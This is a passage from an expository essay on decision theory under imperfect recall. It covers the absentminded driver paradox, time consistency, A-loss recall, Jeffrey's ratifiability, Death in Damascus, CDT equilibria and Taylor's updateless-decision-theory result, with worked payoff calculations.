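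Halpern and Pass see a problem with letting the agent revise its plan this way. An agent that switches plans after left and keeps its plan after right chooses L in one case and R in the other, so it acts differently at two points it supposedly can't tell apart. If it always knows which plan it is following, it can use that to infer whether chance went left or right, so the information set is not an accurate description of what it knows.

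Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, objects more strongly. Suppose the agent sees that chance went left and resolves to continue and choose L. At the last choice it notices nothing unusual, because the original plan also leads there when chance goes right. It will assume it has kept to the plan, infer that chance went right, and choose R, for a payoff of −6. The switch can succeed only if the agent can change its own later beliefs, and Battigalli thinks a tree should show this ability explicitly if the agent has it. Piccione and Rubinstein answer that someone may be unable to memorize a detailed report but still remember what he decided to do after reading it. Both descriptions seem coherent, and which one fits depends on facts about the agent's memory that the tree leaves out.

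Battigalli's version of the problem adds a decision before the chance move. The agent can take 3 and leave, or play on. If it plays on, it sees the outcome of the chance move and can either stop with 2 or guess the outcome later from memory. A correct guess pays 5 after the first outcome and 6 after the second, while a wrong guess pays nothing. The optimal plan is to play on, stop after the first outcome and guess after the second, which is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 6 = 4. Even with the added decision, there is again no time-consistent plan. If the agent plans to leave with 3, it finds at its first decision that it can do better. If it plans to play on, it will want to change its mind after at least one of the two outcomes.

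### A bad plan that survives review

In those examples, reviewing a good plan makes the agent want to abandon it, but in Piccione and Rubinstein's sixth example the agent reviews a bad plan and keeps it. The agent has two information sets, A and B, and can stop or continue at each. Chance determines which set it reaches first, and it reaches the other only if it continues. At either set, it can't tell whether it has already been to the other. The agent never visits the same set twice, so there is no absentmindedness.

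Suppose stopping at the first opportunity yields a payoff of 3, stopping at the second yields 0, and never stopping yields 2. The optimal plan is to stop at both sets, A and B, which guarantees 3. But consider an agent that plans always to continue. At A, it thinks this is equally likely to be its first or second opportunity. Stopping is then worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5. Continuing now and stopping at B, if B is still to come, is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1, while keeping the plan is worth 2. The same holds at B, and mixing between the actions doesn't help, so always continuing is time consistent.

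An agent that plans to continue can change its behaviour at both information sets but sees no reason to. Stopping looks risky because it may be too late, which is possible only because the agent planned to continue. An agent that plans always to stop would know it was at its first opportunity and would be happy to stop. The optimal plan is therefore time consistent too, so the test can't distinguish between the two plans.

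The only sequential equilibrium of a problem can also be a suboptimal plan. Sequential equilibrium requires the agent's plan to be best for the remainder of the problem at every information set, including those the plan never reaches. Kline (2005), in *Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games*, describes a one-player problem without absentmindedness whose only sequential equilibrium is worth 3/2, although another plan is worth 2. Kline explains that the agent maximizes over the remainder of the problem, and nothing requires it to maximize over the whole.

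### How much an agent may forget

With perfect recall, a plan is optimal if and only if it is time consistent. Battigalli explains that a review can't go wrong with perfect recall because an agent that departs from its plan remembers doing so. It can therefore change what it does afterwards without changing what it would have done had it kept to the plan. In the match nature game, the agent can't do this because changing its choice after left would also change the choice its plan relies on after right.

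Piccione and Rubinstein's Proposition 2 extends the equivalence to some problems with imperfect recall. It requires that there be no absentmindedness. It also requires that if two decision points are in the same information set and their histories separate at a chance move, the agent passed through the same information sets on the way to both. Battigalli interprets this condition as saying that the agent remembers what it knew about chance moves but may forget its own choices.

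The proof that optimal plans are time consistent goes as follows.

1. Suppose a plan b is optimal, but at some information set X the agent would prefer to switch to b′. Without absentmindedness, each history passes through X at most once. The ex ante payoff is therefore the contribution from histories that miss X, plus the probability of reaching X times the value at X. Following b until X and b′ from there on would raise it.
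2. This patched plan may be illegitimate. It could require one action at a later information set Y if the agent has been through X, and another if it hasn't. So imagine that the agent can distinguish these two cases. By Isbell's theorem, the enlarged problem has a pure plan at least as good as the patched one.
3. Under a pure plan, only chance can lead the agent to different points in Y. By the condition, either all the points it might reach in Y come after X or none do. It therefore never needs both of the actions that the patched plan assigned to Y, and it can follow an equally good plan in the original problem. That contradicts the assumption that b was optimal.

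For the converse, suppose a plan is time consistent. If the problem begins with the agent's own decision, passing the review at that decision makes the plan optimal. If it begins with chance, the condition ensures that no decision comes before any point in the information sets where the agent may make its first decision, so the plan doesn't affect how likely the agent is to reach those sets. Maximizing the value at each set then maximizes the ex ante payoff. This step fails in the sixth example because A contains both an early point and a late one, and the agent's plan determines how likely it is to be at the late one.

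The password problem satisfies the condition, since its two histories separate at the agent's own choice and chance plays no part. Planning to use L both times, for a payoff of 1, is not time consistent, because at the first choice the agent can see that using R both times would yield 2. By reviewing the plan at that point, the agent finds the optimal one, even though it will forget something important.

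The exact boundary is a condition called A-loss recall, which Kline identified in *Minimum memory for equivalence between ex ante optimality and time-consistency* (2002). Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček explain in *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) that the condition requires every loss of information to be traceable to the agent's forgetting its own action. By their definition, for any two points in the same information set, either the agent took the same sequence of actions to reach both, or at some earlier information set it took one action on the way to one point and a different action on the way to the other.

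A-loss recall permits more forgetting than Proposition 2 does. Suppose a coin is tossed and an agent picks a or b without seeing the result. If it picked a and the coin landed heads, it faces another decision before its last choice. If it picked b and the coin landed tails, it goes straight to the last choice. Every other combination ends the problem. At the last choice, the agent has forgotten everything. Proposition 2 doesn't apply because the two histories separate at the coin toss and pass through different information sets. But remembering whether it picked a or b would be enough for the agent to work out the rest, so its loss of information comes from forgetting its own action. A-loss recall therefore holds, and a plan is optimal exactly when it is time consistent.

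The driver fails the condition because he did not take different actions at any information set on the way to the two intersections. He has taken no action when he reaches the first and has continued once when he reaches the second. The match nature game fails it because the agent forgets an observation of chance, which none of its own actions would reveal. The problem with A and B also fails, because chance determines whether the agent at A has already been to B.

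Kline's result also shows that A-loss recall is necessary, in that any tree without it has some payoffs for which optimality and time consistency do not coincide. With other payoffs on the same tree, they may still coincide. In the variant where the motel is worth 4 and home is worth 1, the driver's best plan at the bar is to continue for certain. His expected payoff at an intersection is a(p + 3p²) + (1 − a)(1 + 3p), which rises with p for any belief a, so he still wants to continue there.

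## Self-ratification as a test of plans

Time consistency tests whether a plan still looks best to someone who is already following it. In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a similar test for ordinary decisions, where nobody forgets anything. He called an option ratifiable if it is best supposing the agent has chosen it. Rabinowicz (1988), in *Ratifiability and stability*, sums up Jeffrey's advice as making decisions one can ratify after making them.

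### Ratifiable options

Jeffrey needed the test because of a difficulty in his own theory. In that theory, the agent values an act A by weighting each possible state of the world K by its probability given the act:

V(A) = the sum over K of P(K | A) × u(A, K).

Newcomb's problem makes trouble for this formula. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if he predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if he predicted that she would also take a second box containing $1,000. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that the million is there, so V favours it. But the contents don't depend on what she does now, and whatever they are, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Causal decision theorists therefore use states that the act can't influence and weight them by their probabilities before the agent supposes anything about her choice:

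U(A) = the sum over K of P(K) × u(A, K).

They call Jeffrey's original approach evidential decision theory.

*Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) makes Jeffrey's informal idea precise by combining the two formulas. Let U(B | A) be the sum over K of P(K | A) × u(B, K). This is the expected utility of act B under the beliefs the agent would have if she learned that she was going to do A. Then A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as large as U(B | A) for every alternative B. As in Piccione and Rubinstein's test, the agent uses the beliefs that go with the option being tested, even when she evaluates a different one.

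If the agent in Newcomb's problem supposes that she takes one box, she believes the closed box contains $1,000,000, and taking both would yield $1,001,000. So taking one box isn't ratifiable. If she supposes that she takes both, she believes the closed box is empty, and leaving the $1,000 behind would make her worse off. Taking both boxes is therefore the only ratifiable option.

Skyrms also shows that an agent who knows herself well enough will expect to choose a ratifiable option. Suppose she knows that she will receive some information and then choose whatever has the highest expected payoff, and she knows how she would break ties. If she supposes she will do A, she can infer only that she will receive one of the pieces of information that would lead her to A. A is the best act given each of these pieces, so it is also the best given that she will receive one of them, because each act's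 expected payoff is then an average over them. Skyrms finds this step in Aumann's 1987 argument that players who know each other to be rational will be in a certain kind of equilibrium.

### When the agent has to randomize

An option is ratifiable if no other option looks better to an agent who believes she has chosen it. This makes ratifiability an equilibrium notion, with the same structure as Nash equilibrium. Some decisions have no ratifiable pure option, just as some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies.

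Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, discusses a well-known case in which a traveller can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo. Death is very good at predicting people's choices and is waiting in the city where he expects to find the traveller. Meeting Death is worth −100 and escaping is worth 0. Whichever city the traveller decides on, he should think that Death is there and wish he had decided on the other.

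Harper's solution is for the traveller to toss a fair coin. He assumes that Death can predict that the traveller will toss it but not how it will land. The traveller then thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so going to either one is worth −50, and so is tossing the coin. He has no reason to depart from the plan to toss it, so the plan is ratifiable. If the coin favoured Damascus, Death would be more likely to be there, so the traveller would prefer to go to Aleppo.

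The traveller might not even need a coin. Skyrms models deliberation as a gradual process in which an agent who leans towards an option updates his beliefs on that leaning and then recalculates. The traveller ends up evenly divided between the cities. Harper argues that someone stuck at this point has turned himself into a random device, and would carry out the half-and-half mixture if he had to act. *Back to ratificationism?* suggests that an agent really chooses between states of mind, including states of indecision. Mixtures would then always be available to an ideal agent, though the post leaves open what to do when indecision is itself punished.

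Halpern (2018) proves in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* that a ratifiable option always exists if the agent can randomize and two assumptions hold. The first is that randomizing has no side effects, so that a mixture of two acts yields the corresponding mixture of their outcomes. The second is that randomizing has no evidential value of its own, so that the agent's beliefs given a mixture are the corresponding mixture of her beliefs given each act. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which can also be used to prove that Nash equilibria exist.

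In Halpern's example of how the second assumption can fail, a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, he thinks the agent won't choose. Neither box is ratifiable, but an even mixture is. Now suppose he puts the money in the red box whenever he predicts the agent will randomize. An agent who decides on any mixture should then think the money is in the red box and prefer to choose red outright, so no option is ratifiable.

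The other assumption fails if randomizing has a cost. Suppose the traveller has to pay a fee, however small, to toss his coin. Once he has decided to toss it, either city is worth −50 to him, while the toss is worth −50 minus the fee, so he would rather pick a city without tossing. But neither city is ratifiable, so he has no ratifiable option. Halpern credits Reed Richter with showing in 1984 that costs can have this effect, and points out that a fee for randomizing likewise leaves rock-paper-scissors without an equilibrium.

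Harper treats ratifiability as a requirement of rational choice. He calls cases with no ratifiable option "genuinely pathological" and accepts that his theory makes no recommendation in them. Halpern replies that randomizing takes mental effort, so there is nothing strange about a penalty for it. He would have the agent choose whatever is best by her present beliefs and accept that she may regret it. Halpern seems right about the penalty, and a theory that makes no recommendation whenever a coin toss costs a cent can't be a complete account of rational choice. Ratifiability also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In one example from *Back to ratificationism?*, the only ratifiable pure option pays a cent, although the alternatives are almost sure to pay at least a dollar.

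### Repeating the driver's review

Schwarz, in *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, compares the absentminded driver to the traveller. If the driver has no random device, then whether he plans to exit or to continue, the other option looks better to him, so he keeps switching plans no matter how often he reconsiders.

With a random device the review does settle. Recall that a thirder who plans to continue with probability p would prefer, at an intersection, to continue with probability 2/3 − p/2. In other words, his preferred probability is

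r(p) = (4 − 3p)/6.

The iteration below applies this formula repeatedly, which Piccione and Rubinstein don't do. It starts from the optimal plan and uses the probability preferred at each review as the plan for the next review.

| Reviews so far | Plan p | Belief that he is at the first intersection | Preferred probability r(p) | Value of the plan at the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 | 1.33 |
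| 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/12 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 5/12 | 12/17 | 11/24 | 1.15 |
| Limit | 4/9 | 9/13 | 4/9 | 1.19 |

Subtracting 4/9 from both sides of the formula gives

r(p) − 4/9 = −½ (p − 4/9).

Each review therefore halves the driver's distance to 4/9 and moves him to the other side of it, so he ends up at the time-consistent plan from any starting point. But the reviews don't make him steadily better off. He loses a third of a point in the first review, gains most of it back in the second, and ends up with less than he had after the second.

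How one interprets the repetition matters. A driver who changes his plan from 2/3 to 1/3 on the road still got there by following the old plan, so he has no obvious reason to recalculate his position as though he had been following the new one, unless he thinks he would have gone through the same review at any earlier intersection. Alternatively, the rows could describe successive nights, on each of which the driver sets out with the plan he wished he'd had the night before.

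The shortfall isn't peculiar to the payoffs of 4 and 1. Suppose the first exit pays 0, home pays h and the motel pays m, where m isn't negative and h is more than twice m. The best plan at the bar is to continue with probability h/(2(h − m)), and the same calculation as before gives

r(p) = h/(2(h − m)) − p/2.

The reviews converge on h/(3(h − m)), which is always two-thirds of the optimal probability.

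A fee for randomizing is also less of a problem for the driver than for the traveller. The traveller tosses a coin between cities that look equally good to him, so any fee makes the toss worse than choosing either city directly. Randomizing gives the driver a chance of continuing now and exiting later, which no pure plan can. At an intersection, the 4/9 plan looks worth about 1.64 to him, compared with 1.23 for exiting and 1 for always continuing. If each use of the randomizing device costs a small amount c, the plan that survives review shifts only slightly, to (4 − c)/9.

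### Signs and causes

In the cases that concerned Jeffrey, the agent's act is evidence about a state that it doesn't cause. His later chapter *Decision* calls such acts "mere symptoms" of conditions the agent would promote or prevent if she could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of two people who think alike and must each decide, without contact, whether to cooperate. If one cooperates, that is good evidence that the other will, but it doesn't cause the other to. Similarly, the traveller's decision to go to Aleppo doesn't send Death there.

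The driver's plan as a whole affects where he is, since he reaches the second intersection only by continuing at the first. His present choice can't affect where he is now, because if he is at the second intersection, he is there as a result of an earlier draw. But his present choice can be evidence about that draw, since he presumably reasoned the same way at the first intersection. Much of the disagreement about the driver is over whether he should consider his whole plan or his present decision when he reviews his plan.

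Savage's theory can't express either relation. In it, an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state, and only states have probabilities. Skyrms points out that the probability of a state given an act therefore isn't defined, so one can't state the ratifiability condition without adding something from Jeffrey's theory. In the traveller's case, states of the kind Savage requires are at least easy to find, namely "Death is in Damascus" and "Death is in Aleppo". The driver's natural candidates are "I am at the first intersection" and "I am at the second", but their probabilities depend on what he does at intersections.

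Piccione and Rubinstein mention one possible resolution of the paradox, without committing to it. One could drop the requirement that an agent maximize its expected payoff given its beliefs, but only at information sets where the probabilities of the histories depend on what the agent does at that same set. The driver would then have no reason to act on the calculation that makes him want to exit more often, and he could keep the plan he made at the bar.

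The exemption would cover only absentmindedness, because an agent's action at an information set can affect the probabilities of the histories in that set only if the agent can pass through the set more than once. In the match nature game, where the agent forgets a chance move, it would still want to abandon the optimal plan. The proposal also gives no guidance to a driver who reaches an intersection with a bad plan, or who never made one. He still has to decide, and he was supposed to do so by maximizing his expected payoff.

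### Type Y or N

In their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein turn the review into a test for a computer program. The program takes the payoffs of the three destinations as input and returns the "rational" probability of continuing. The driver runs it at every intersection. He can then type Y to act on its answer, or N to replace the program with one that continues with some other probability p\* at this and any later intersection. It seems that a driver with a truly rational program should type Y whatever p\* is.

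Suppose the program's answer is 2/3, and the driver believes that he typed Y at any earlier intersection. Typing Y keeps the optimal plan, which looks worth 8/5 to him at an intersection, as before. Typing N is worth

(3/5)(4p\* − 3p\*²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p\*) = 8/5 + (6/5)p\* − (9/5)p\*².

This is more than 8/5 for every p\* between 0 and 2/3, so he should type N for any replacement in that range. The best replacement is again 1/3.

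For the driver always to be willing to type Y, the program's answer has to be the best response to the beliefs it produces. Only 4/9 meets this condition. (Their reply describes the plan as continuing with probability 5/9, which must be a slip, because 5/9 is its probability of exiting.)

Piccione and Rubinstein add that it is easy to find a test that this plan fails, though they don't give one. The simplest test is to ask the driver the same question at the bar. He would then replace 4/9 with 2/3 and raise his expected payoff from 32/27 to 4/3.

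He would also replace it on the road if typing N changed only what he does at the present intersection and left the program in place for any later one. Under the 4/9 plan he is at the first intersection with probability 9/13. Exiting now is worth (4/13) × 4 = 16/13. If he continues now, he gets 1 if he is at the second intersection, and if he is at the first he can expect 8/3 from following the program at the next. Continuing is therefore worth

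(9/13) × (8/3) + (4/13) × 1 = 28/13,

and he should type N if the replacement is to continue for certain. The optimal 2/3 passes this version of the test. But it passes only because both actions then look equally good to him, so a fee for randomizing would leave him with no plan that passes, just as it does the traveller.

Schwarz describes a review that no plan survives even when randomizing is free. Home pays 1 and the other destinations pay 0, so the best plan at the bar is to continue with probability 1/2. The driver is a halfer, and he considers using a different coin at the present intersection while holding fixed how the toss at the second would come out. If his plan is p and the new coin continues with probability p′, Schwarz values the new coin at

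(1 − p/2)(1 − p) × p′/(2 − p′) + (p/2)(1 − p′).

With p = 1/2, keeping the fair coin is worth 1/4 and continuing for certain is worth 3/8. (The post gives the second value as 1/2, but its general formula gives 3/8.) At every p, the value curves upwards in p′, so one of the two certain actions always beats any genuine mixture. Neither certain action is stable, so the driver keeps changing his mind.

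The trouble comes from the term p′/(2 − p′), which is the halfer's probability that he will continue, given that he is at the first intersection. It is lower than the p′ he set the coin to. Grove and Halpern's table of trips and positions showed the same mismatch. Since the driver knows how the coin works and trusts it, it seems more likely that this way of valuing a coin is wrong than that he has no acceptable plan.

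*Lost memories and useless coins* extends the comparison and finds that the four combinations of halfing or thirding with evidential or causal decision theory lead to four different solutions. Even with the original payoffs, the self-ratifying probability of continuing is 4/9 for a thirder who can revise everything he will do from now on, 1/2 for a double halver who does the same, and 2/3 for a thirder who can change only his present action. Whether a plan is self-ratifying therefore depends on which beliefs the driver uses to review it and how much of his behaviour he takes himself to be changing.

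## Choosing only the present action

A thirder who follows the optimal plan wants to deviate from it at an intersection only if he thinks he is also choosing his action at the next one. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) hold that the driver at an intersection determines only his action there. They add that "whatever reasoning obtains at one must obtain also at the other", and that he knows this. He can coordinate his two choices only at the bar, before he sets out. They conclude that the driver considers different things on the road than at the bar, but that there is no paradox or inconsistency.

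The driver can predict that he follows the same plan at the other intersection, because the same reasoning applies at both. He controls only the present action, so he holds that prediction fixed while he considers doing something else at this intersection.

### What each action is worth

If the driver continues with probability q at the other intersection, then as a thirder he assigns probability 1/(1 + q) to being at the first intersection and q/(1 + q) to being at the second.

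Exiting pays 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second, so it is worth

4q/(1 + q).

If he continues at the first intersection, he meets the second, where he exits with probability 1 − q and continues with probability q. This is worth 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q. If he continues at the second, he gets 1. Continuing is therefore worth

(4 − 3q)/(1 + q) + q/(1 + q) = (4 − 2q)/(1 + q).

| Probability q of continuing at the other visit | Exit now | Continue now | What he prefers |
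|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | Continue |
| 4/9 | 1.23 | 2.15 | Continue |
| 2/3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | Indifferent |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Exit |

Continuing is better than exiting by (4 − 6q)/(1 + q). If q is below 2/3, he wants to continue for certain, and if it is above 2/3, he wants to exit for certain. But he knows that he reasons the same way at both intersections, so he can't expect to act differently at the two. Only q = 2/3 is stable, and this is the plan he chose at the bar.

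In the earlier review, a driver following this plan thought that switching to 1/3 from now on would raise his expected payoff from 8/5 to 9/5. Changing only the present draw would leave it at 8/5, since both actions are worth that much. The extra 1/5 comes entirely from changing what he does at the second intersection before he has reached it. He is at the first with probability 3/5, the new plan takes him on to the second with probability 1/3, and once there he expects 3 under the new plan instead of 2 under the old one, so the gain is 3/5 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/5. If Aumann and colleagues are right that he can't change his later action in advance, this gain disappears.

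Since a driver with the 2/3 plan is indifferent between his two actions, Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* asks how this calculation is supposed to output 2/3. It reports the answer that causal decision theorists give the traveller who is trying to avoid Death, which is to find the plan under which every option looks equally good and follow it. On its own, this seems a weak reason to use one probability rather than another. It is less of a problem if the driver already has a plan from the bar and only wants to know whether to abandon it, and Aumann and colleagues do assume that he made one there.

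Wei Dai makes a related complaint in a forum post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*. Since the driver could remember or recompute the best plan from the bar and carry it out, Dai asks why anyone would prefer a more complicated criterion that also needs a probability of being at the first intersection. There is no good reason to prefer it if the aim is to find a plan. But Piccione and Rubinstein had claimed that maximizing one's expected payoff on the road conflicts with following the optimal plan, and answering that claim requires working out what maximizing on the road involves.

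### CDT equilibrium

Piccione and Rubinstein had already worked out this kind of review in their original paper, with help from discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson. They started from a standard model of people who change their minds, which treats the decision maker as several selves, one for each information set. The selves have the same payoff, and their plans form an equilibrium. This doesn't help the driver. He has only one information set, so a single self controls both intersections and the only plan it will keep is again 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore gave each visit a separate self, who expects his "twin-self" to follow the plan whatever he does now.

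To state the condition in general, take a plan b and an information set X that the agent reaches with positive probability. Let μ(h) be the thirder's probability of being at decision point h. Let Q(h, a) be the expected payoff if the agent is at h, takes action a once, and then follows b, even if it comes back to X. The plan is a CDT equilibrium if, at every such X, every action a that b sometimes takes satisfies

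the sum over h in X of μ(h) × Q(h, a) ≥ the sum over h in X of μ(h) × Q(h, a′)

for every alternative a′. The name refers to causal decision theory, since the agent considers only what its present action causes. Piccione and Rubinstein call such a plan modified multiself consistent, and Aumann and colleagues call it action-optimal.

Every ex ante optimal plan is a CDT equilibrium (Piccione and Rubinstein, Proposition 3), but some CDT equilibria are not ex ante optimal.

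### Why an optimal plan passes

Over the 900 trips, a driver following the optimal plan visits the first intersection 900 times and the second about 600 times. Continuing instead of exiting on a single visit to the first raises his expected payoff from 0 to 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2. Doing so at the second lowers it by 3, from 4 to 1. The total gains and losses balance, since 900 × 2 = 600 × 3.

If he planned to continue with probability 1/3, he would visit the second intersection only about 300 times. Continuing instead of exiting would gain him 3 on each visit to the first intersection and still lose him 3 on each visit to the second. The total gain would be 2,700 − 900 = 1,800, or 2 per trip. The slope of his expected payoff as calculated at the bar, 4 − 6p, is also 2 when p = 1/3.

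This match holds in general. Suppose an agent shifts a small probability ε from action a to action a′ at an information set that it visits N times on average. It will then switch actions on about εN visits per run. Sometimes it will switch twice in one run, but the probability of this is of order ε², which is negligible when ε is small. One can therefore value each switch as though the agent followed the original plan everywhere else. The ex ante payoff changes by about

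ε × the sum over h in X of P(h) × [Q(h, a′) − Q(h, a)],

where P(h) is the probability of passing through h. A thirder's belief μ(h) is P(h)/N, so dividing by ε gives

slope of the ex ante payoff = N × (the thirder's expected gain from changing one visit).

For the driver, the right-hand side is (1 + p) × (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), which is 4 − 6p.

Suppose a plan sometimes takes a, although a′ looks better to the agent at a visit. The slope is then positive, so shifting a little probability from a to a′ would improve the plan. The original plan therefore wasn't optimal.

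The argument applies only to small shifts in p. Moving from p = 1/3 to p = 1/2 produces a gain of 1/4, but multiplying the slope at p = 1/3, which is 2, by the size of the shift gives 1/3. This estimate is 1/12 too high because it ignores the chance that the driver switches to continuing at both intersections on the same trip and drives past his home.

Piccione and Rubinstein prove the proposition by differentiating the payoff. In the driver's case, c is the probability of continuing and e is the probability of exiting, treated as separate variables. The payoff at the bar is 4ce + c². Its derivative is 4e + 2c with respect to c and 4c with respect to e. At c = 2/3 and e = 1/3, both derivatives are 8/3. Dividing by the average of 5/3 intersections per trip gives 8/5, the value of each action in the table. The derivative of c² is 2c because the driver continues twice on the way to the motel.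 A thirder also counts that trip twice, once for each visit, so his beliefs give it exactly the same weight as the derivative does.

The same accounting explains why a thirder who can revise everything from now on chooses p = 4/9. At the first intersection, his expected payoff changes with p at a rate of 4 − 6p, of which −3p comes from what he will do if he reaches the second. At the second intersection the rate is −3, and he gets there an average of p times per trip, so this adds another −3p. The total is 4 − 9p, which is zero at p = 4/9. This driver counts the loss from continuing at the second intersection twice, once when he looks ahead to it and once when he considers that he might already be there.

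### What the result needs

Proposition 3 depends on thirding. Under the optimal plan, a double halver thinks he is at the first intersection with probability 2/3. If he changes only his present action, exiting is worth 4/3 to him and continuing is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3, so he deviates from the plan. His only stable plan is to continue with probability (13 − √73)/6, or about 0.74, which is worth about 1.32 when evaluated at the bar. This is a reason to combine thirding with the view that the driver controls only his present action. It doesn't show that thirding is the right rule for beliefs, because a double halver might be wrong about what he controls.

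The agent also has to be able to randomize, since the proof shifts a small amount of probability between actions. A driver without a random device still wants to abandon his plan of always continuing, even if he changes only the present action, and no other pure plan ratifies itself either. Piccione and Rubinstein defend their interest in such drivers by arguing that rationality is always relative to a given set of options, which need not include random devices. This seems right, so the appeal to present control resolves the paradox only for drivers who can randomize.

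A further condition is that every decision point belongs to exactly one information set. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, drops this assumption and constructs a counterexample to Proposition 3. One can see how it might fail with a driver whom Piccione and Rubinstein mention as lying outside their model. At the first intersection he knows where he is, but at the second he thinks he could be at either. His best plan is to continue when he is sure and exit when he is unsure, which always takes him home. Yet if he counts visits under this plan, he gives each intersection probability 1/2 when he is unsure. Exiting is then worth 2, while continuing is worth

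½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5.

He therefore wants to abandon a perfect plan. He could have avoided this by noticing that being unsure means he is at the second intersection. The slope identity fails because changing what he does when unsure affects only the second intersection, while his beliefs lead him to expect a gain at the first.

### Taylor's version

*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Jessica Taylor, 2016) proves the same result in a different framework. UDT, or updateless decision theory, chooses the ex ante optimal plan, and SIA is the forum name for thirding. In Taylor's environments, an agent moves from state to state until it reaches a terminal state, which has a utility. In each state it receives an observation, and its choice can depend only on that observation, so states that produce the same observation form an information set.

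The environment can return to an earlier state, so there may be no limit on how many times the agent faces the same choice. Taylor assumes only that the expected number of steps is finite, so the setup covers agents that a finite decision tree can't represent.

The proof goes as follows.

1. Fix a policy. Let Q(s, a) be the expected utility of being in state s, taking action a once, and following the policy after that. Let F(s) be the expected number of visits to s.
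2. When the agent receives observation o, weight each state that produces o by F(s). These weights are a thirder's beliefs before dividing by their total. Taylor leaves out the division so that the definition still works for observations that never occur.
3. Call the policy locally optimal if every action it sometimes takes after o maximizes the weighted sum of Q(s, a).
4. Now make the policy take a′ slightly more often after o, and a slightly less often. Starting from any state, this has an immediate effect proportional to Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) if the state produces o, and no immediate effect otherwise. Any later effect comes from the states that follow, where the same calculation applies.
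5. Adding up these effects from the initial state gives the sum of F(s) × [Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)] over the states that produce o. If this is positive, the change improves the policy. A policy that isn't locally optimal therefore can't be optimal.

Step 4 replaces the argument about double switches. Q already includes everything that happens later under the original policy, so the agent can count each visit separately and still account for how an action affects which states come next.

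Taylor describes an updateless agent as one that follows causal decision theory with a thirder's beliefs, plus some way to ensure that its policy is the best overall and not just locally optimal. A reader commenting on the post calls the theorem a powerful self-ratification principle and points out that it had already appeared in Piccione and Rubinstein's paper.

### Two drivers instead of one

In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa argues that decision problems can and should be described without absentmindedness, so that no path passes through an information set more than once. He replaces the driver with two agents who have the same payoffs. One of them, chosen at random with equal probability, acts at the first intersection, and the other acts at the second if the car gets there.

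Suppose the agents continue with probabilities p₁ and p₂. If the first agent moves first, the expected payoff is 4p₁(1 − p₂) + p₁p₂, and if the second does, it is 4p₂(1 − p₁) + p₁p₂. The average is

2(p₁ + p₂) − 3p₁p₂.

If both use the same p, this is 4p − 3p², as in the original problem. But each agent controls only one of the two probabilities. The slope in p₁ is 2 − 3p₂, so the first agent wants to continue if p₂ is below 2/3, wants to exit if it is above 2/3, and is indifferent at 2/3. The same holds for the second agent. The only symmetric equilibrium is therefore for both to continue with probability 2/3.

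An agent in this game can apply Bayes' rule directly. It acts first with probability 1/2 and second with probability q/2, where q is the other agent's probability of continuing. When called on to act, it should therefore believe that it is at the first intersection with probability 1/(1 + q). This is the thirder's belief, reached without having to decide how to count two visits on the same path. The gain from continuing is the same as the driver's, (4 − 6q)/(1 + q).

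The game also has equilibria that don't exist in the driver's problem. In one, one agent always continues and the other always exits. If the agent who continues moves first, the car gets home and both receive 4, but if the agent who exits moves first, both receive 0. The average is 2, which is more than the driver's maximum of 4/3.

Neither agent would do better by switching actions. The agent who continues acts only at the first intersection, where continuing yields a payoff of 4 and exiting yields 0. The agent who exits always acts and is equally likely to be at either intersection, so exiting has an expected payoff of 2 and continuing has an expected payoff of 1.

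The driver can't do this because he doesn't know which of the two agents he is. If he woke up with a red badge at one intersection and a blue one at the other, in random order, he could continue on red and exit on blue, and he would also average 2. Gilboa's agents know from their names which agent they are, though not where they are. The driver has no such badge, so only the symmetric equilibrium corresponds to a plan he can follow.

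Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that anybody would think of the trip as a game between two selves, each equally likely to move first and each taking the other's behaviour as given. They also object that Gilboa's formulation makes the paradox disappear by definition, since it rules out a driver who controls what he does at the next intersection. The second objection is more serious, because Gilboa's argument that the 2/3 plan is stable assumes that the driver is like two agents, which is the point in dispute.

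### Is a change here evidence about the other intersection?

Aumann and colleagues call the idea that a driver could change his action at an intersection where he isn't a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein ask in reply what psychic process would lead him to believe that a change now is a one-off and tells him nothing about what he will do later in identical circumstances. Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, similarly object that the driver's selves at the two intersections are stages of one person and reason the same way, so if one chose differently, the other probably would too.

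A causal decision theorist can accept that changing his action now would be evidence about the driver's choice at the other intersection, but deny that this matters. If the driver is at the second intersection, he has already made his choice at the first. If he is at the first, he will forget this choice before he reaches the second, so it can affect the second choice only by determining whether he gets there. On this view, he should evaluate each action while holding the other choice fixed, for the same reason that he should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

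This reply relies heavily on the driver's forgetting. An ordinary person who decides to behave differently from now on can do so by remembering the decision. If the driver remembered making such a decision at an intersection, he would know that he was now at the second, and he wouldn't be absentminded. To change what he does next, he would need something that alters his later behaviour without his noticing. The original story contains nothing that does this, but the program in Piccione and Rubinstein's test could, if typing N replaced it and he couldn't tell at the next intersection that he was running a replacement.

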